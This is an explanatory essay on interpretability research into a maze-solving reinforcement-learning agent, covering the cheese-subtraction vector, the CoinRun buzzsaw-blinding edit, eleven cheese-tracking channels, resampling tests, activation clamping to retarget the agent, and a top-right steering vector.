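Turner suggests that the 14 by 14 network might need a smaller coefficient. For the 2 by 2 network, he had to show seed 16 instead of his usual seed 0, because this agent doesn't go to the cheese in seed 0 anyway. Mini and colleagues go further, saying that neither the 1 by 1 nor the 2 by 2 network pursued cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 region. Either way, the 2 by 2 case adds little evidence. That leaves twelve networks besides the original, all of which behaved as hoped.

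The wide-region networks are perhaps the most useful of these. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents go to the cheese more reliably, so the vector's success can't depend on the agent seeking cheese only some of the time. However, the networks share an architecture, a training algorithm and a game, so the replication doesn't show that the technique would work if any of those changed.

In one exception, adding the vector to the 6 by 6 network increased cheese-seeking in seed 0, although subtracting it had much the same effect as in the 5 by 5 network. This is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the blinding hypothesis, in which the network either detects the cheese or doesn't. It is consistent with a looser version, in which the signal for cheese can vary in strength and some networks still respond to more of it. One maze is not enough evidence to decide between the two versions.

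Turner judged these results by looking at arrow plots. He reran the notebook from the original study with a different network loaded, but its statistical charts use saved data from the 5 by 5 network, so they didn't update. There is good reason to believe the effect exists in the other networks, but there is no number for them comparable to the fall from 0.81 to 0.03. Turner also found that the subtraction can be combined with a vector that draws the agent to the top-right corner.

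### An earlier case of blinding in CoinRun

Before the maze work, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had blinded a game-playing network to an object in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020). Their agent was trained on CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin. Their network was also convolutional and had no memory, and they also edited it about halfway through, at the third of five convolutional layers.

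They first used integrated gradients to calculate each activation's contribution, positive or negative, to the network's estimate of future reward. They then reduced these contributions to a handful of directions using non-negative matrix factorization, which compresses a large table of numbers into a few recurring patterns. Several of the directions matched particular objects, such as coins, buzzsaws or enemies moving left.

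If $u$ is the direction for buzzsaws, a list with one number per channel, the matrix

$$P=I-\frac{uu^{T}}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}}$$

removes whatever part of the activations lies along $u$ and leaves the rest alone. Hilton and colleagues multiplied the weights of the next layer by $P$, so that this layer could no longer read the buzzsaw direction. Each direction turned out to lie almost entirely in one channel, so the edit was nearly the same as cutting that channel off.

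Each version of the agent played 10,000 levels. The original agent failed 0.37% of levels because of buzzsaws. After the edit, this rose to 12.76%, while failures because of enemies stayed about the same. Blinding the agent to enemies moving left raised the failure rate due to those enemies from 0.16% to 4.69%. Failures due to enemies moving right also rose, from 0.12% to 0.97%, possibly because enemies in CoinRun can turn around.

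Hilton and colleagues then made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, and it failed 32.20% of levels because of them. The edit had raised the buzzsaw failure rate about 39% of the way to this rate. Repeating the procedure raised it around 50% of the way at most before the agent's other abilities suffered, and they concluded that the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

Subtracting the cheese vector seems to come closer to complete blindness than the CoinRun edit does, at least in mazes like seeds 0 and 12. This may be because the vector contains everything the cheese adds to the layer across all 128 channels, including any that nobody has identified, while the CoinRun edit removes only one direction. However, the CoinRun study has a measured benchmark for true invisibility, which makes its claim of partial blindness more precise than anything the maze team reported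 about the cheese vector.

The March post says that Hilton and colleagues used optimization to find their edits, whereas its own were designed by hand. Hilton and colleagues describe their model as "hand-edited". Both descriptions are fair, because the researchers found the directions with matrix factorization, which is an optimization procedure, but chose which direction to remove and wrote the edit themselves.

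The CoinRun edit works wherever the object is, whereas a cheese vector hides cheese only at or near one position. The edit changes convolutional weights, which apply at every position, so the agent becomes partly blind to buzzsaws anywhere on the screen and stays that way. Turner at first gave a 70% probability that simple vector arithmetic would do at least as well as the buzzsaw edit. He lowered this to 40% when he realized that buzzsaws move across the agent's field of view, then raised it to 60% after further results.

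## Eleven channels that follow the cheese

The cheese vector covers all 128 channels of the edited layer, so its success doesn't show which channels carry the information about the cheese. To find out, the 2023 team built a maze editor connected to a display of the network's activations, which updated whenever someone moved a wall or the cheese. Peli Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector changed and noticed channel 55, which had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere.

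Grietzer then set all of channel 55 to zero and looked at the arrow plots for dozens of mazes. The agent's pull towards the cheese became slightly but reliably weaker, and he saw no other effect on its behavior. This result would make sense if the channel carried some of the information about the cheese and little else that the agent needs. Because the effect was small, other channels probably carried the information too.

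Grietzer and Turner inspected all 128 channels by eye and found eleven whose positive values moved when the cheese moved: channels 7, 8, 42, 44, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89, 99 and 113. Mini and colleagues call these the cheese-tracking channels. They describe the network's representation of the cheese as redundant because so many channels encode its position.

There are probably more than eleven such channels. A search by eye finds channels with an obvious bright spot, but could easily miss one in which the cheese shows up as a dip or as a faint change over a pattern of walls. Mini and colleagues also think there are more cheese-related mechanisms to find, because moving the real cheese redirects the agent better than editing all eleven channels does.

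Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, independently studied the same network and had much more trouble finding where it represented the cheese. In the first layer, individual channels responded to walls, paths and corners. In a layer of the next block, some channels picked out the mouse, but none picked out the cheese alone. They also grouped positions by their values across all channels at once. In the first layer, this let them identify groups for the mouse and the cheese, so the information was present but spread over several channels. At the layer with channel 55, none of their grouping methods gave clear results.

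This is weak evidence against the eleven channels. A single maze provides only 256 positions at that layer, each with 128 numbers, which is very little data for finding groups. Moving only the cheese is a more sensitive method, because any activation that changes must depend on the cheese.

### Borrowing activations from another maze

A channel with a bright spot at the cheese might also carry information about the nearby walls or the mouse, and later layers might use that information. Setting the channel to zero can't rule this out. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) points out that ablation, or removing part of a network, can show that the part matters but not what information it carries.

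The alternative, causal scrubbing, replaces an activation with one from another input that should mean the same thing. Suppose someone thinks that an activation $A$ in a small network only represents whether the first number in the input is greater than 3. This is true of both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so running the network on the first input with the value of $A$ from the second should give the same output. If the output changes, $A$ also represents something else.

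For the maze agent, the hypothesis is that

$$h_{\text{11 channels}}=f(\text{cheese position}),\qquad h_{\text{117 others}}=g(\text{whole image}),$$

and that later layers compute the move from the two together. "Position" means the position in the image, as it did for the cheese vector. Everything else about the maze has to reach the later layers through the other 117 channels. If this is right, activations from any maze with its cheese in the same place should do equally well. The resampling test in the March post by Mini and colleagues works like this:

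1. Run the unedited network with the mouse on each open square of the maze and record the action probabilities.
2. Generate a second maze with its cheese at the same position, run the network on it once, and store the values of the eleven channels.
3. Return to the first maze and run the network on each open square again, this time overwriting the eleven channels with the stored values.
4. Do the same with a second maze picked at random, where the cheese is usually somewhere else.

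If the hypothesis is exactly right, step 3 has no effect, while step 4 makes the agent act as if the cheese were somewhere else. The stored values don't change as the mouse moves, so the test removes information about both the mouse's position and the walls from the eleven channels. Because the stored values are ones the network actually produces, inserting them disrupts the network less than inserting zeros or random noise would.

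The arrow plots fit the hypothesis well. In seed 0, borrowing from a maze with the same cheese position changed the action probabilities by 0.2% on average, though another draw gave a higher figure. Borrowing from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed them by 1.3%. In seed 60, where the team replaced only channels 42, 55, 77 and 88, the figures were 0.3% and 1.0%.

The agent went to the borrowed cheese position when it was near the top right, but usually went to the top right instead when the position was in the bottom right. The unedited agent treats real cheese in much the same way, since the cheese's distance from the top-right corner is the strongest predictor of whether the agent goes to it. The borrowed activations therefore seem to act like a real change in the cheese's position, even when the agent doesn't go there.

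### Two measurements of different strength

Mini and colleagues repeated the test in 200 mazes and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of mazes when the activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The second figure would be 0% if the channels affected the agent only through the cheese's position, so they conclude that the channels also have a weak influence through something else.

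The 40% is harder to interpret. Moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the best move either, since the new position might lie down the same branch or be somewhere the agent ignores. The natural comparison is how often the most likely action changes when the experimenter moves the real cheese to the same place, but Mini and colleagues don't report this. If that figure were 45%, the eleven channels would account for nearly all of the cheese's influence on this choice, but if it were 80%, perhaps half. They also don't report a comparison with eleven random channels for this measurement.

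That comparison does exist for the other measurement, which covers every open square in the first 30 mazes. At each square, the researchers calculated the total variation distance between the old and new action probabilities,

$$\mathrm{TV}=\tfrac12\sum_a\lvert p(a)-p'(a)\rvert,$$

which is the amount of probability that shifts from some actions to others. They then averaged over squares and mazes.

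| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Randomly chosen maze |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location in the other maze affects the results for the cheese-tracking channels, in the predicted direction, and makes little difference for the random channels. But if the hypothesis were true, the 0.88% should be close to zero, and it is about 70% of the 1.26%. It is also higher than either figure for the random channels, which the hypothesis doesn't cover. Turner found these results somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true, and the paper says much the same.

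The team offers two explanations. The first is that they probably picked channels with an unusually large effect on behavior, so any disturbance to them shows up more. A little evidence supports this. Resampling channel 55 alone changed the probabilities by 0.18% with the cheese in the same place and 0.31% with a random maze, while resampling channel 52, which they chose at random, changed them by 0.06% in both cases. This could explain why 0.88% is higher than 0.60%, but not why it is above zero, because a channel that depends only on the cheese's position should pass the test however influential it is.

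The other explanation is that the average change can be small even when the changes at the few squares that matter are large. Most squares in a maze are in corridors, where only one direction makes sense. If a maze has 100 open squares and resampling shifts 0.8 of the probability at the decision square and changes nothing else, the average change is only 0.008, yet the mouse now usually ends up somewhere else. A shift of 0.008 at every square would give the same average but hardly be noticeable.

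I think this second explanation is probably right, at least in part.

At the decision square, a different cheese position changed the outcome 3.6 times as often as the same position did, but the averages over all squares differ by a factor of only 1.4. This would happen if replacing the channels caused many small, harmless changes whatever the source, and a false cheese position added a few large ones. The team didn't publish the distribution of changes across squares, which would show whether this explanation is correct.

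A commenter on the March post by Mini and colleagues suggested avoiding the problem by comparing where the mouse ends up in the long run. The action probabilities determine how likely the mouse is to step from any square to any other, and repeatedly multiplying this table of probabilities by itself gives the long-run distribution of the mouse's position. Each change in the action probabilities would then count in proportion to its effect on the mouse's destination. The October paper kept the average and added the count at decision squares, which serves a similar purpose.

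The post and the paper also describe the procedure differently. In the post, all eleven channels take their values from one alternative maze, but the paper's steps, read literally, generate new mazes for each channel. If the paper's version is correct, the eleven channels in the random condition would point to up to eleven different places, and the 1.26% would measure the effect of contradictory signals instead of a single false position. Both give identical figures, so one description must be inaccurate.

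Chan and colleagues warn that a hypothesis may be wrong even if it passes their test, and this one passes only approximately. The results are fairly good evidence for the weaker claim that the eleven channels affect behavior mainly by carrying the cheese's position, and that they also carry some other information that has a smaller effect.

### The negative values

The values in channel 55 are usually around −0.2 away from the cheese, with no obvious pattern, and around +0.6 at the cheese. Mini and colleagues suspected that only the positive values matter.

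The architecture gives some reason to think so. The ReLU at the start of the next residual block discards negative values, so they can affect the move only through the residual connection that skips the block. That connection carries them to the first convolution of the third block, so the architecture alone doesn't make them irrelevant.

The resampling test is further evidence that later layers rely little on the negative values. By this layer, a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can affect only 25 of the 256 activations in a channel, and a pixel in the middle can affect 100. Most of the negative values are therefore too far from the cheese to depend on it, and must come from the walls and other features nearby. Resampling takes the channel from another maze with the cheese in the same position, so it replaces these values with ones computed from that maze's walls. If later layers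 relied on the original values, the agent's behavior should have suffered more than it did.

The team also replaced all of channel 55 with an artificial grid that was −0.2 everywhere except for one large positive value. This redirected the agent about as well as changing only the one activation. The agent was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, presumably because the grid had erased the positive values at the cheese's location.

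These results make it likely that the negative values have little effect, but they could still account for some of the 0.88% change. Setting only the negative values to zero would be a more direct test, and the post mentions this edit without giving a result. The conclusion may also be specific to this agent. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found that, in a later agent with several targets, strongly negative activations mark the regions the agent still has to visit.

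### Between the channels and the move

A full account of the cheese circuit would explain how the network computes the eleven channels from the pixels and how later layers turn them into a move, but no one has explained either yet. Mini and colleagues identified a set of inputs to circuits for the goal of reaching the cheese, although they write of finding the circuits themselves. Seven convolutions and a fully connected layer separate these channels from the action probabilities. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* found channels in the last convolutional layer that correspond to directions of movement, but the layers between those and the eleven channels remain unexplained.

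Channel 42 follows the cheese much as channel 55 does, but editing it seems to have a different effect. Setting an activation in channel 88 to a high value works much like the same edit in channel 55, while in channel 42 the effect seems to be limited to certain parts of the maze, possibly including the top-right corner. Ulisse Mini also found evidence from integrated gradients, the attribution method used in the CoinRun study, that later layers use channels 42 and 55 differently. When the team later selected seven "effective" channels for redirecting the agent, they left out channels 7, 42, 44 and 99.

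In a comment on the March post, Grietzer suggested that each channel acts as a gate to a slightly different computation, which encourages the agent to go to the cheese under slightly different conditions. For instance, one might matter most when the cheese is near the corner, and another when it is near the mouse. This would fit the shard description, in which the agent's attraction to cheese consists of smaller parts. It would also explain why the network has so many channels with nearly the same content.

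This is still a conjecture, which could be tested by removing one channel at a time and recording the kinds of maze in which the agent's choice changes. The architecture narrows down the possible explanations for channel 42. A convolution applies the same weights everywhere, so the later convolutions can treat the top right differently only by combining channel 42 with other information found there, such as the edge of the maze. The fully connected layer has separate weights for each position, so the difference could also arise in that layer.

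### Reading the weights of a bilinear agent

The ReLUs make it difficult to follow a signal through those layers. Whether a ReLU passes a value on or blocks it depends on the input, so the weights alone don't determine how one layer affects the next. Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, avoided the problem by training a new agent without ReLUs. They adapted a method that *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024) had used for fully connected layers.

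In their network, each channel multiplies the outputs of two convolutions. If $x$ is the patch of input under the window, and $u$ and $v$ are the two filters, the output is

$$(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=x^{T}Qx,\qquad Q=\tfrac12\,(uv^{T}+vu^{T}).$$

The same formula holds for every input. To study a combination of channels, the researchers add up the matrices with suitable weights and break the total into its eigenvectors $f_k$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

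$$x^{T}Qx=\sum_k\lambda_k\,(f_k\cdot x)^2.$$

Each $f_k$ is a filter called an eigenfilter, and the sign of $\lambda_k$ shows whether it raises or lowers the output. The calculation needs only the weights.

Agents of this kind learned about as well as a similar network with ReLUs in four Procgen games, including Maze. Oozeer and colleagues then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, on the maze agent to distinguish 2,000 mazes with cheese at position (8, 14) from 2,000 mazes without cheese there. Probes on the outputs of the residual blocks had F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that balances misses and false alarms) of at least 99.88%, while probes on the convolutions inside those blocks scored 69% or less. Since a residual block adds its input to the result of its convolution, this suggests that the network mostly carries the cheese's position forward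 unchanged.

A probe has a weight for every cell in every channel. Oozeer and colleagues used singular value decomposition to separate these weights into patterns over channels and patterns over space. The largest component accounted for 30% of the variance, and it took 16 to reach 90%. Here too, the information about the cheese was spread over many channels, although some of the spread may come from how the probe was fitted.

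They traced the largest channel pattern back to the filters of the preceding layer. The top positive filter responded to many features of the maze but most strongly to the cheese. The top negative filter reduced the response to the other features without erasing the one to the cheese. Together, the two filters form a cheese detector, which explains how a layer computes the cheese's position more specifically than any explanation given for channel 55.

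The evidence that the agent uses this detector is much weaker. The published ablations removed filters from ordinary channels, without singling out the filters that detect cheese, and measured how well the agent solved mazes. Performance recovered fully when each channel kept its top two filters, but this had to happen. Scaling $u$ and $v$ to equal length without changing their product gives

$$(u\cdot x)(v\cdot x)=\tfrac14\Big[\big((u+v)\cdot x\big)^2-\big((u-v)\cdot x\big)^2\Big],$$

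so a single channel never has more than two eigenfilters, and keeping two means keeping everything. Oozeer and colleagues acknowledge that this ablation reveals nothing more detailed than that the two filters must work together.

They also found the filters hard to interpret from the weights alone. To know which direction to analyze, they needed the probe, which required labelled mazes. Their analysis traces the cheese signal back through one layer and leaves interactions across several layers for future work. Explaining the difference between channels 42 and 55 would require tracing signals forward through seven convolutions, and the method can't be applied to that network because it uses ReLUs. Retraining the network in bilinear form would make the method usable, but the new network might divide the information about the cheese among its channels differently.

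## Redirecting the agent by setting single activations

Copying activations from the cheese-tracking channels in another maze can send the mouse to a place with no cheese, but this requires a second maze with cheese in the right position. Turner suspected that a cruder method, adding an artificial bright spot elsewhere in channel 55, might also move the mouse if later layers use the bright spot there to locate the cheese. It worked, though in his eagerness to try it he forgot to write down a prediction first.

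The experimenter picks a destination in the maze, finds the matching cell in channel 55's 16 by 16 grid, and sets that cell to +5.5 at every step. The edit does not change the other 32,767 activations at that layer. The mouse then often walks to the part of the maze that matches the edited cell. Mini and colleagues show four examples. The mouse ignores the real cheese and goes to the chosen place in three of them, and the edit fails in the fourth.

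The real cheese stays in the maze during these runs, so channel 55 still has its natural positive activation there, and the other ten cheese-tracking channels still mark the true position. The edited activation competes with these signals by being much larger. Channel 55 is normally about +0.6 at the cheese, so +5.5 is roughly nine times the natural value. The March post by Mini and colleagues explains the choice of +5.5 only by saying that higher values are more effective.

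The mouse still follows the corridors competently when the network's channels contain contradictory information about the cheese's position, even when it goes to the wrong place. This wasn't obvious in advance. According to the post, the network might have used the cheese's position to work out where the top right of the maze was, in which case conflicting channels could have seriously damaged its navigation.

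The edit gives the later layers a value far above the usual one, which limits what it shows about how the network normally operates. The same issue arises in a later agent with several targets. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* reports that clamping one location in a channel also works in that agent, but mostly at values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activations.

### More channels, smaller values

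The team also tried clamping the matching cell in several channels at once. One version sets it to +2.3 in the seven "effective" channels (8, 55, 77, 82, 88, 89 and 113), and another sets it to +1.0 in all eleven. The researchers tuned the sizes of the edits; for channel 55, they tried a range of values by hand on the maze from seed 0 and kept the one that worked best. The results therefore come from edits at a favourable strength and in a favourable layer.

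Even the largest version changes only eleven activations, or 0.03% of the layer. Respondents to TurnTrout's questionnaire gave probabilities from 1% to 40% that hand edits to at most 0.01% of activations, or about three, could redirect the agent in three quarters of mazes. One respondent thought such control was probably impossible with any number of edits, but also guessed that editing would be easy if an early layer had a "cheese channel". This respondent was mainly unsure whether the edit would still trigger cheese-seeking in a different quadrant of the maze.

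In seed 0, the single-cell edit works reliably in the top half of the maze and less well in the bottom half, and the March post describes this as a pattern across mazes. To avoid showing only successes, the team also published results for the eleven-channel edit on the first three mazes they generated at random. In one of the three, seed 45,874, the edits had little success in making the agent head for a chosen place.

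In their October paper, Mini and colleagues ran a similar check on the single-cell edit. They clamped the cells from their four examples in fifteen mazes of the same size. Retargeting often failed for cells far from the route to the top-right corner, and the mouse went to its usual destination instead. In some mazes, the most probable route didn't change for any of the cells.

### Normalized path probability

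To measure this over whole mazes, the researchers needed a number for how strongly the policy leads to any given square. They used the normalized path probability, which is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the shortest path to that square. If the path runs from the start $s_0$ to the target $s_t$ in $t$ steps, and $a_i$ is the move that follows the path from square $s_i$, then

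$$P_{\text{path}}(s_t\mid\pi)=\left(\prod_{i=0}^{t-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\right)^{1/t},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, with or without an edit. For the starting square itself, the score is the probability of doing nothing.

Suppose a square is three steps away and the policy gives the correct moves probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The chance of walking straight there is their product, 0.36. The score is the cube root of that product, about 0.71. Taking the root keeps distant squares from scoring lower just because each extra step multiplies the product by another number below 1. A policy that gives each correct move a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 however long the path is.

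A score of 0.7 is easy to misread as a 70% success rate. If every step on a 20-step path has a probability of 0.7, the chance of following the path without a single wrong move is

$$0.7^{20}\approx 0.0008,$$

or 0.08%. However, this is not the chance of arriving either, because a mouse can make a wrong move and recover. If the other 0.3 at each step went entirely to standing still, the mouse would be certain to arrive eventually, after about 29 moves on average.

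The same score can also occur when failure is almost certain. Suppose that on another 20-step path, nineteen correct moves each have a probability of 0.95 and the remaining one, at a junction, has a probability of 0.01. The score is about 0.76, although the mouse takes the wrong branch at that junction almost every time. This case is extreme, because when an edit fails, the policy usually also points back towards the junction from squares beyond it, which lowers the score further. But it shows that easy moves along corridors can keep the score high despite a bad decision at the one square where the choice matters.

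The score also doesn't depend on whether the mouse stops at the target. A square that the mouse always runs through on its way to the corner gets a high score, though most people wouldn't call that sending the agent there. The measure is reasonable for comparing different edits on the same targets, but counting the endpoints of simulated runs would be a better way to estimate how often the mouse ends up where the experimenter wants it.

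### Results over the first hundred mazes

Mini and colleagues applied the measure to seeds 0 to 99. They treated each open square of a maze as a target in turn, made the edit for that square, and calculated the score. They then coloured each square by its score to make a retargetability heatmap. They drew heatmaps for the unedited policy, the channel 55 edit and the eleven-channel edit, and a fourth with the network unedited and real cheese on the target.

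The other three heatmaps use mazes with the cheese removed, to reduce variance. In these mazes the artificial signal only had to overcome the agent's tendency to go to the top right, while in the demonstrations it had to outweigh real cheese somewhere else. An edit that scores well in these heatmaps could therefore do worse in an ordinary maze.

On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 for channel 55 alone and 0.695 for all eleven channels. The paper calls the improvement slight, but it would matter more on a long path because the difference applies at every step. At a constant 0.647 per step, the mouse would follow a 20-step path perfectly about 0.017% of the time, compared with about 0.07% at 0.695. However, the sample is small for a difference of 0.048. Mazes come in twelve sizes, so only about eight of the first hundred are likely to be 13 by 13.

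The direction of the difference is better supported than its size, since editing more channels worked better across maze sizes. Setting all eleven channels to +1.0 worked best, followed by setting the seven effective channels to +2.3, and then channel 55 alone to +5.5. A larger activation on one channel evidently can't replace smaller activations on several.

This fits Grietzer's suggestion that each channel feeds a slightly different computation. The better result with all eleven channels than with the seven is a little surprising, because the four extra channels include channel 42, whose effect the team didn't know how to use reliably. Either those four channels help, or +2.3 was not the best value for the seven.

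### Distance from the usual route

In the heatmap for the unedited policy, scores are high along the path from the start to the top-right corner and fade on the branches that lead away from it. The edits enlarge the high-scoring area but keep this basic pattern. For the seven-channel edit, Mini and colleagues averaged the scores of targets by their distance in steps from the path to the corner. The average is about 0.9 for targets on the path, drops below 0.3 by 25 steps away, and levels off at around 0.2 beyond that.

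The 0.9 is weak evidence that the edit works, since the unedited mouse tends to pass through those squares anyway. The measure itself also causes some of the decline. Every route starts along the path to the corner, where the agent moves readily, and then leaves it, so routes to more distant targets have a larger share of their steps off the path. Suppose the edited policy gives each of ten shared steps a probability of 0.95 and each step off the path a probability of 0.5. A target 5 steps off the path then scores 0.77 and one 25 steps off scores 0.60, although the edit is equally effective at each off-path step in both cases.

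A second graph in the paper helps distinguish this from a real loss of control. It plots the score with the edit divided by the score without it. The ratio peaks at about 5 for targets near the path and then declines, but stays above 1 at all distances. If the edit were equally effective everywhere, the ratio should grow with distance, because the steps affected by the edit would make up a larger share of the route. Since the ratio declines, the edit probably does become less effective farther from the path.

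The averages for distant targets are noisier than the others because they come from fewer mazes. Only large mazes have squares that far from the path. Still, a ratio above 1 means that the edit makes even remote squares easier to reach on average, though not by enough to get the mouse there reliably.

### Moving the real cheese

The fourth heatmap is the most informative because it provides a realistic standard for judging the edits. The unedited agent often ignores real cheese that is far from the corner, so even an edit that imitates cheese perfectly should fail in the same places and score below 1.

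Putting real cheese on the target redirected the agent better than any of the edits, so Mini and colleagues think there are cheese-related mechanisms beyond the eleven channels. If the cheese affected behaviour only through those channels, editing them to represent cheese at the target should work about as well as putting it there.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the edits imitate cheese poorly even within the eleven channels. Real cheese presumably produces a different value in each channel and affects several neighbouring cells, whereas the edit sets one cell in each channel to the same value. The gap between the edits and real cheese could come from the missing channels, the crudeness of the signal, or both.

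Researchers could separate these explanations by resampling all eleven channels from a maze with real cheese at the target, which would give every channel its natural pattern, and calculating the same score. If the score matched the one for real cheese, the crude edits would explain the gap. If it fell well short, the missing influence would have to pass through other channels. The published resampling tests don't settle this, because they measure changes in the action probabilities, not how well the agent reaches each square.

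### Small mazes and large ones

The 2023 sources give conflicting accounts of how maze size affects retargeting. In the March post, Mini and colleagues say that the agent seems easier to retarget in the maze from seed 72,660, the largest of their three random examples. Turner wrote later that month that the agent tends to be harder to retarget in smaller mazes, and that he didn't know why. In the October paper, however, the average score for each of the three versions of the edit falls as mazes get larger.

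The measurements are more systematic than the earlier impressions, but the two may be about different things. In a 3 by 3 maze, every square is on or near the path to the corner, so scores are high even without an edit. A large maze has many remote squares that lower its average. Someone watching the mouse would notice how much the edit changed its route, which can't change much in a small maze. Both observations could therefore be correct, because large mazes could have lower final scores but larger improvements. Plotting the ratio of edited to unedited scores against maze size would show whether they do.

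The cheese may also contribute, since the paper's experiments removed it and the post's demonstrations did not. In a small maze the real cheese is always close to the mouse, so it competes more strongly with the edited activation.

Small mazes might also be hard to steer in because of the layer's resolution. At about 1.6 maze squares per cell, a 5 by 5 maze covers only about three cells in each direction and a 3 by 3 maze about two. Clamping one cell can't precisely target a single square of such a maze, and the later convolutions spread the cell's influence over its neighbours. In a 25 by 25 maze, the same edit targets a small part of the maze. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to compare targets near the centre of a cell with targets on the boundary between two.

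### The two far corners

The closest thing to a success rate for difficult targets is an informal estimate. A reader of the March post by Mini and colleagues asked how often the team could send the mouse to the top left or bottom right of the largest mazes, with the cheese in its usual place in the top right. Turner, who had not run the statistics, guessed about 50% for the top left and about 14% for the bottom right, with edits to around eleven activations. He thought that also subtracting the cheese vector might improve these figures, though this would change every activation in the layer.

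One respondent to TurnTrout's questionnaire was 75% confident that the team would find no easy edit, even one changing almost 10% of the activations, that got the agent to these two corners of very large mazes at least a third of the time. If Turner's guesses are roughly right, the respondent was too pessimistic about the top left and correct about the bottom right.

The difference between the corners is odd, because they are mirror images across the diagonal from the start to the top right, and there is no obvious reason why the maze generator would favour one. On average they should be equally far from the path to the top-right corner, so distance from that path can't explain why one is more than three times as easy to reach. The square region where training placed the cheese is symmetrical too. The estimates are rough, but they agree with the observation that edits work better in the top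 half of seed 0. The network may have learned a stronger tendency to go up than to go right, which the averages over distance would conceal.

Mini and colleagues call the network's representations of its goals "retargetable", but also say that they could only partially control the policy, which is the more precise description. Changing a single activation can make the agent walk to a place it would otherwise have passed by, a large effect for such a small edit. The effect is strongest for places near the route the agent would have taken anyway, and weaker in parts of the maze where the agent also tends to ignore real cheese. Setting the activation can give the agent an additional destination, but the agent is still drawn to the top right, where the reward always was during training, and often goes there instead.

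## Adding a vector that draws the agent to the top-right corner

Editing the cheese-tracking channels gives the agent a new destination but doesn't change its tendency to head for the top right. Following that tendency, the agent sometimes stops before it reaches the corner. In the maze from seed 0, the unedited network's arrows lead towards the top right and then converge on a dead end below the corner. Peli Grietzer noticed that the agent heads for the top right more strongly when the top-right-most square it can reach is closer to the extreme top right of the grid.

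Turner used this observation to make a second steering vector. Someone on the team had objected that if adding vectors to activations was such a good way to steer networks, they should have found more than the cheese vector. Turner agreed, and decided he would be much more pessimistic if he couldn't find another within a day. After five minutes of thought, he had a first idea that he gave a 30% chance of working, and it succeeded.

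### Two mazes that differ in one corridor

The top-right vector is the difference between the activations for a maze with an opened path to the extreme top-right and the activations for the original maze. The mouse is on its starting square $s$ in both pictures and the cheese $c$ stays where it is. If $m$ is the original maze and $m'$ the one with the extra corridor, then

$$t = A(m',c,s) - A(m,c,s),$$

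where $A$ stands for the activations at the same layer as before. The experimenter adds $\alpha t$ at every step of the run.

According to *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, the maze generator always leaves the top-right square of a maze open. So the extra corridor presumably runs outside the original maze, through the wall that fills the rest of the grid. A maze that fills the whole grid would then have no room for this corridor, but Mini and colleagues say the procedure works for any maze.

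The formula in the main text of their paper is different. It subtracts the opened maze from the original one, and it also removes the cheese from the opened maze. The paper's appendix and Turner's post both give the recipe above, and the printed formula is almost certainly a slip. It can be rewritten as

$$A(m,c,s)-A(m',\varnothing,s) = -t+\big[A(m',c,s)-A(m',\varnothing,s)\big],$$

and the bracket is a cheese vector for the opened maze. Adding the printed version would thus mean subtracting the top-right vector and adding a cheese vector. Each of those edits does almost nothing by itself, whereas the paper reports a strong effect.

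With the correct recipe, when the mouse is on the starting square, adding $t$ once to the activations for $m$ gives exactly the activations for $m'$, so the network makes the move it would make if the corridor were there. The same is true elsewhere in the maze until the mouse comes within about fifteen squares of the corridor, because the convolutions have a limited reach. In the maze that supplied the vector, an edit with a coefficient of 1 therefore has nearly the same effect as opening the corridor, which Grietzer had already observed. Other coefficients and other mazes are better tests of the vector, because their results don't follow automatically from how it was computed.

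### Results at the decision squares and in seed 0

Mini and colleagues measured the vector's effect at the decision squares of 100 mazes. Adding the vector raised the probability of moving towards the corner, but subtracting it did not lower that probability. They call the increase strong but don't quantify it, which makes it hard to compare with the cheese vector's effect.

The individual examples, which Turner picked, mostly show what happens later in the run. In seeds 0 and 22, the unedited mouse heads for a dead end, but with the vector added it goes to the corner. In seed 2, the vector makes the mouse much more likely to go to the corner. These examples are evidence that the vector can bring the mouse all the way to the corner. The 100-maze test doesn't measure this, because an agent could turn towards the corner at every decision square and still get stuck just below it.

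He tried several coefficients in seed 0:

| Coefficient | Effect in seed 0 |
|---|---|
| −1 | Basically none |
| 0.5 | Minor |
| 1 | Strong attraction to the corner, mostly in the upper right quadrant |
| 5 | In the right-most column, the mouse goes up instead of down |
| 10 | Mostly unaffected, but more likely to go up in the right-most column |
| 20 | Much more likely to go down or left, wherever it is |

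Turner concludes that the attraction to the corner is easy to adjust, with a coefficient of 0.5 adding a little and 1 or 2 adding more. The table supports this between 0.5 and 1, but the effect seems to level off above 1, and the policy breaks down somewhere between 10 and 20. As with the cheese vector, optimizing the coefficient made no appreciable difference.

When the steering breaks down at 20, the mouse prefers the two directions that lead away from the corner. The action probabilities are therefore not random, though Turner describes them as garbage. The vector is zero in parts of the layer far from the corridor, so even at 20 it doesn't change the activations around a mouse in the bottom left. The mouse's moves still change there, which means the vector affects them later in the network, probably in the fully connected layer, where every position can affect the output.

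Adding the vector usually has less effect in smaller mazes, and in seed 1 it had none. This may be because the mouse in a small maze is never far from the corner and may go there even without the vector.

### Using one maze's vector in another

The vector from seed 0 also works in seed 2, where the edited mouse ignores the cheese and goes to the top-right corner. In seed 28, the mouse doesn't quite reach the corner. Turner describes the vector's influence in that maze as "go up and then right".

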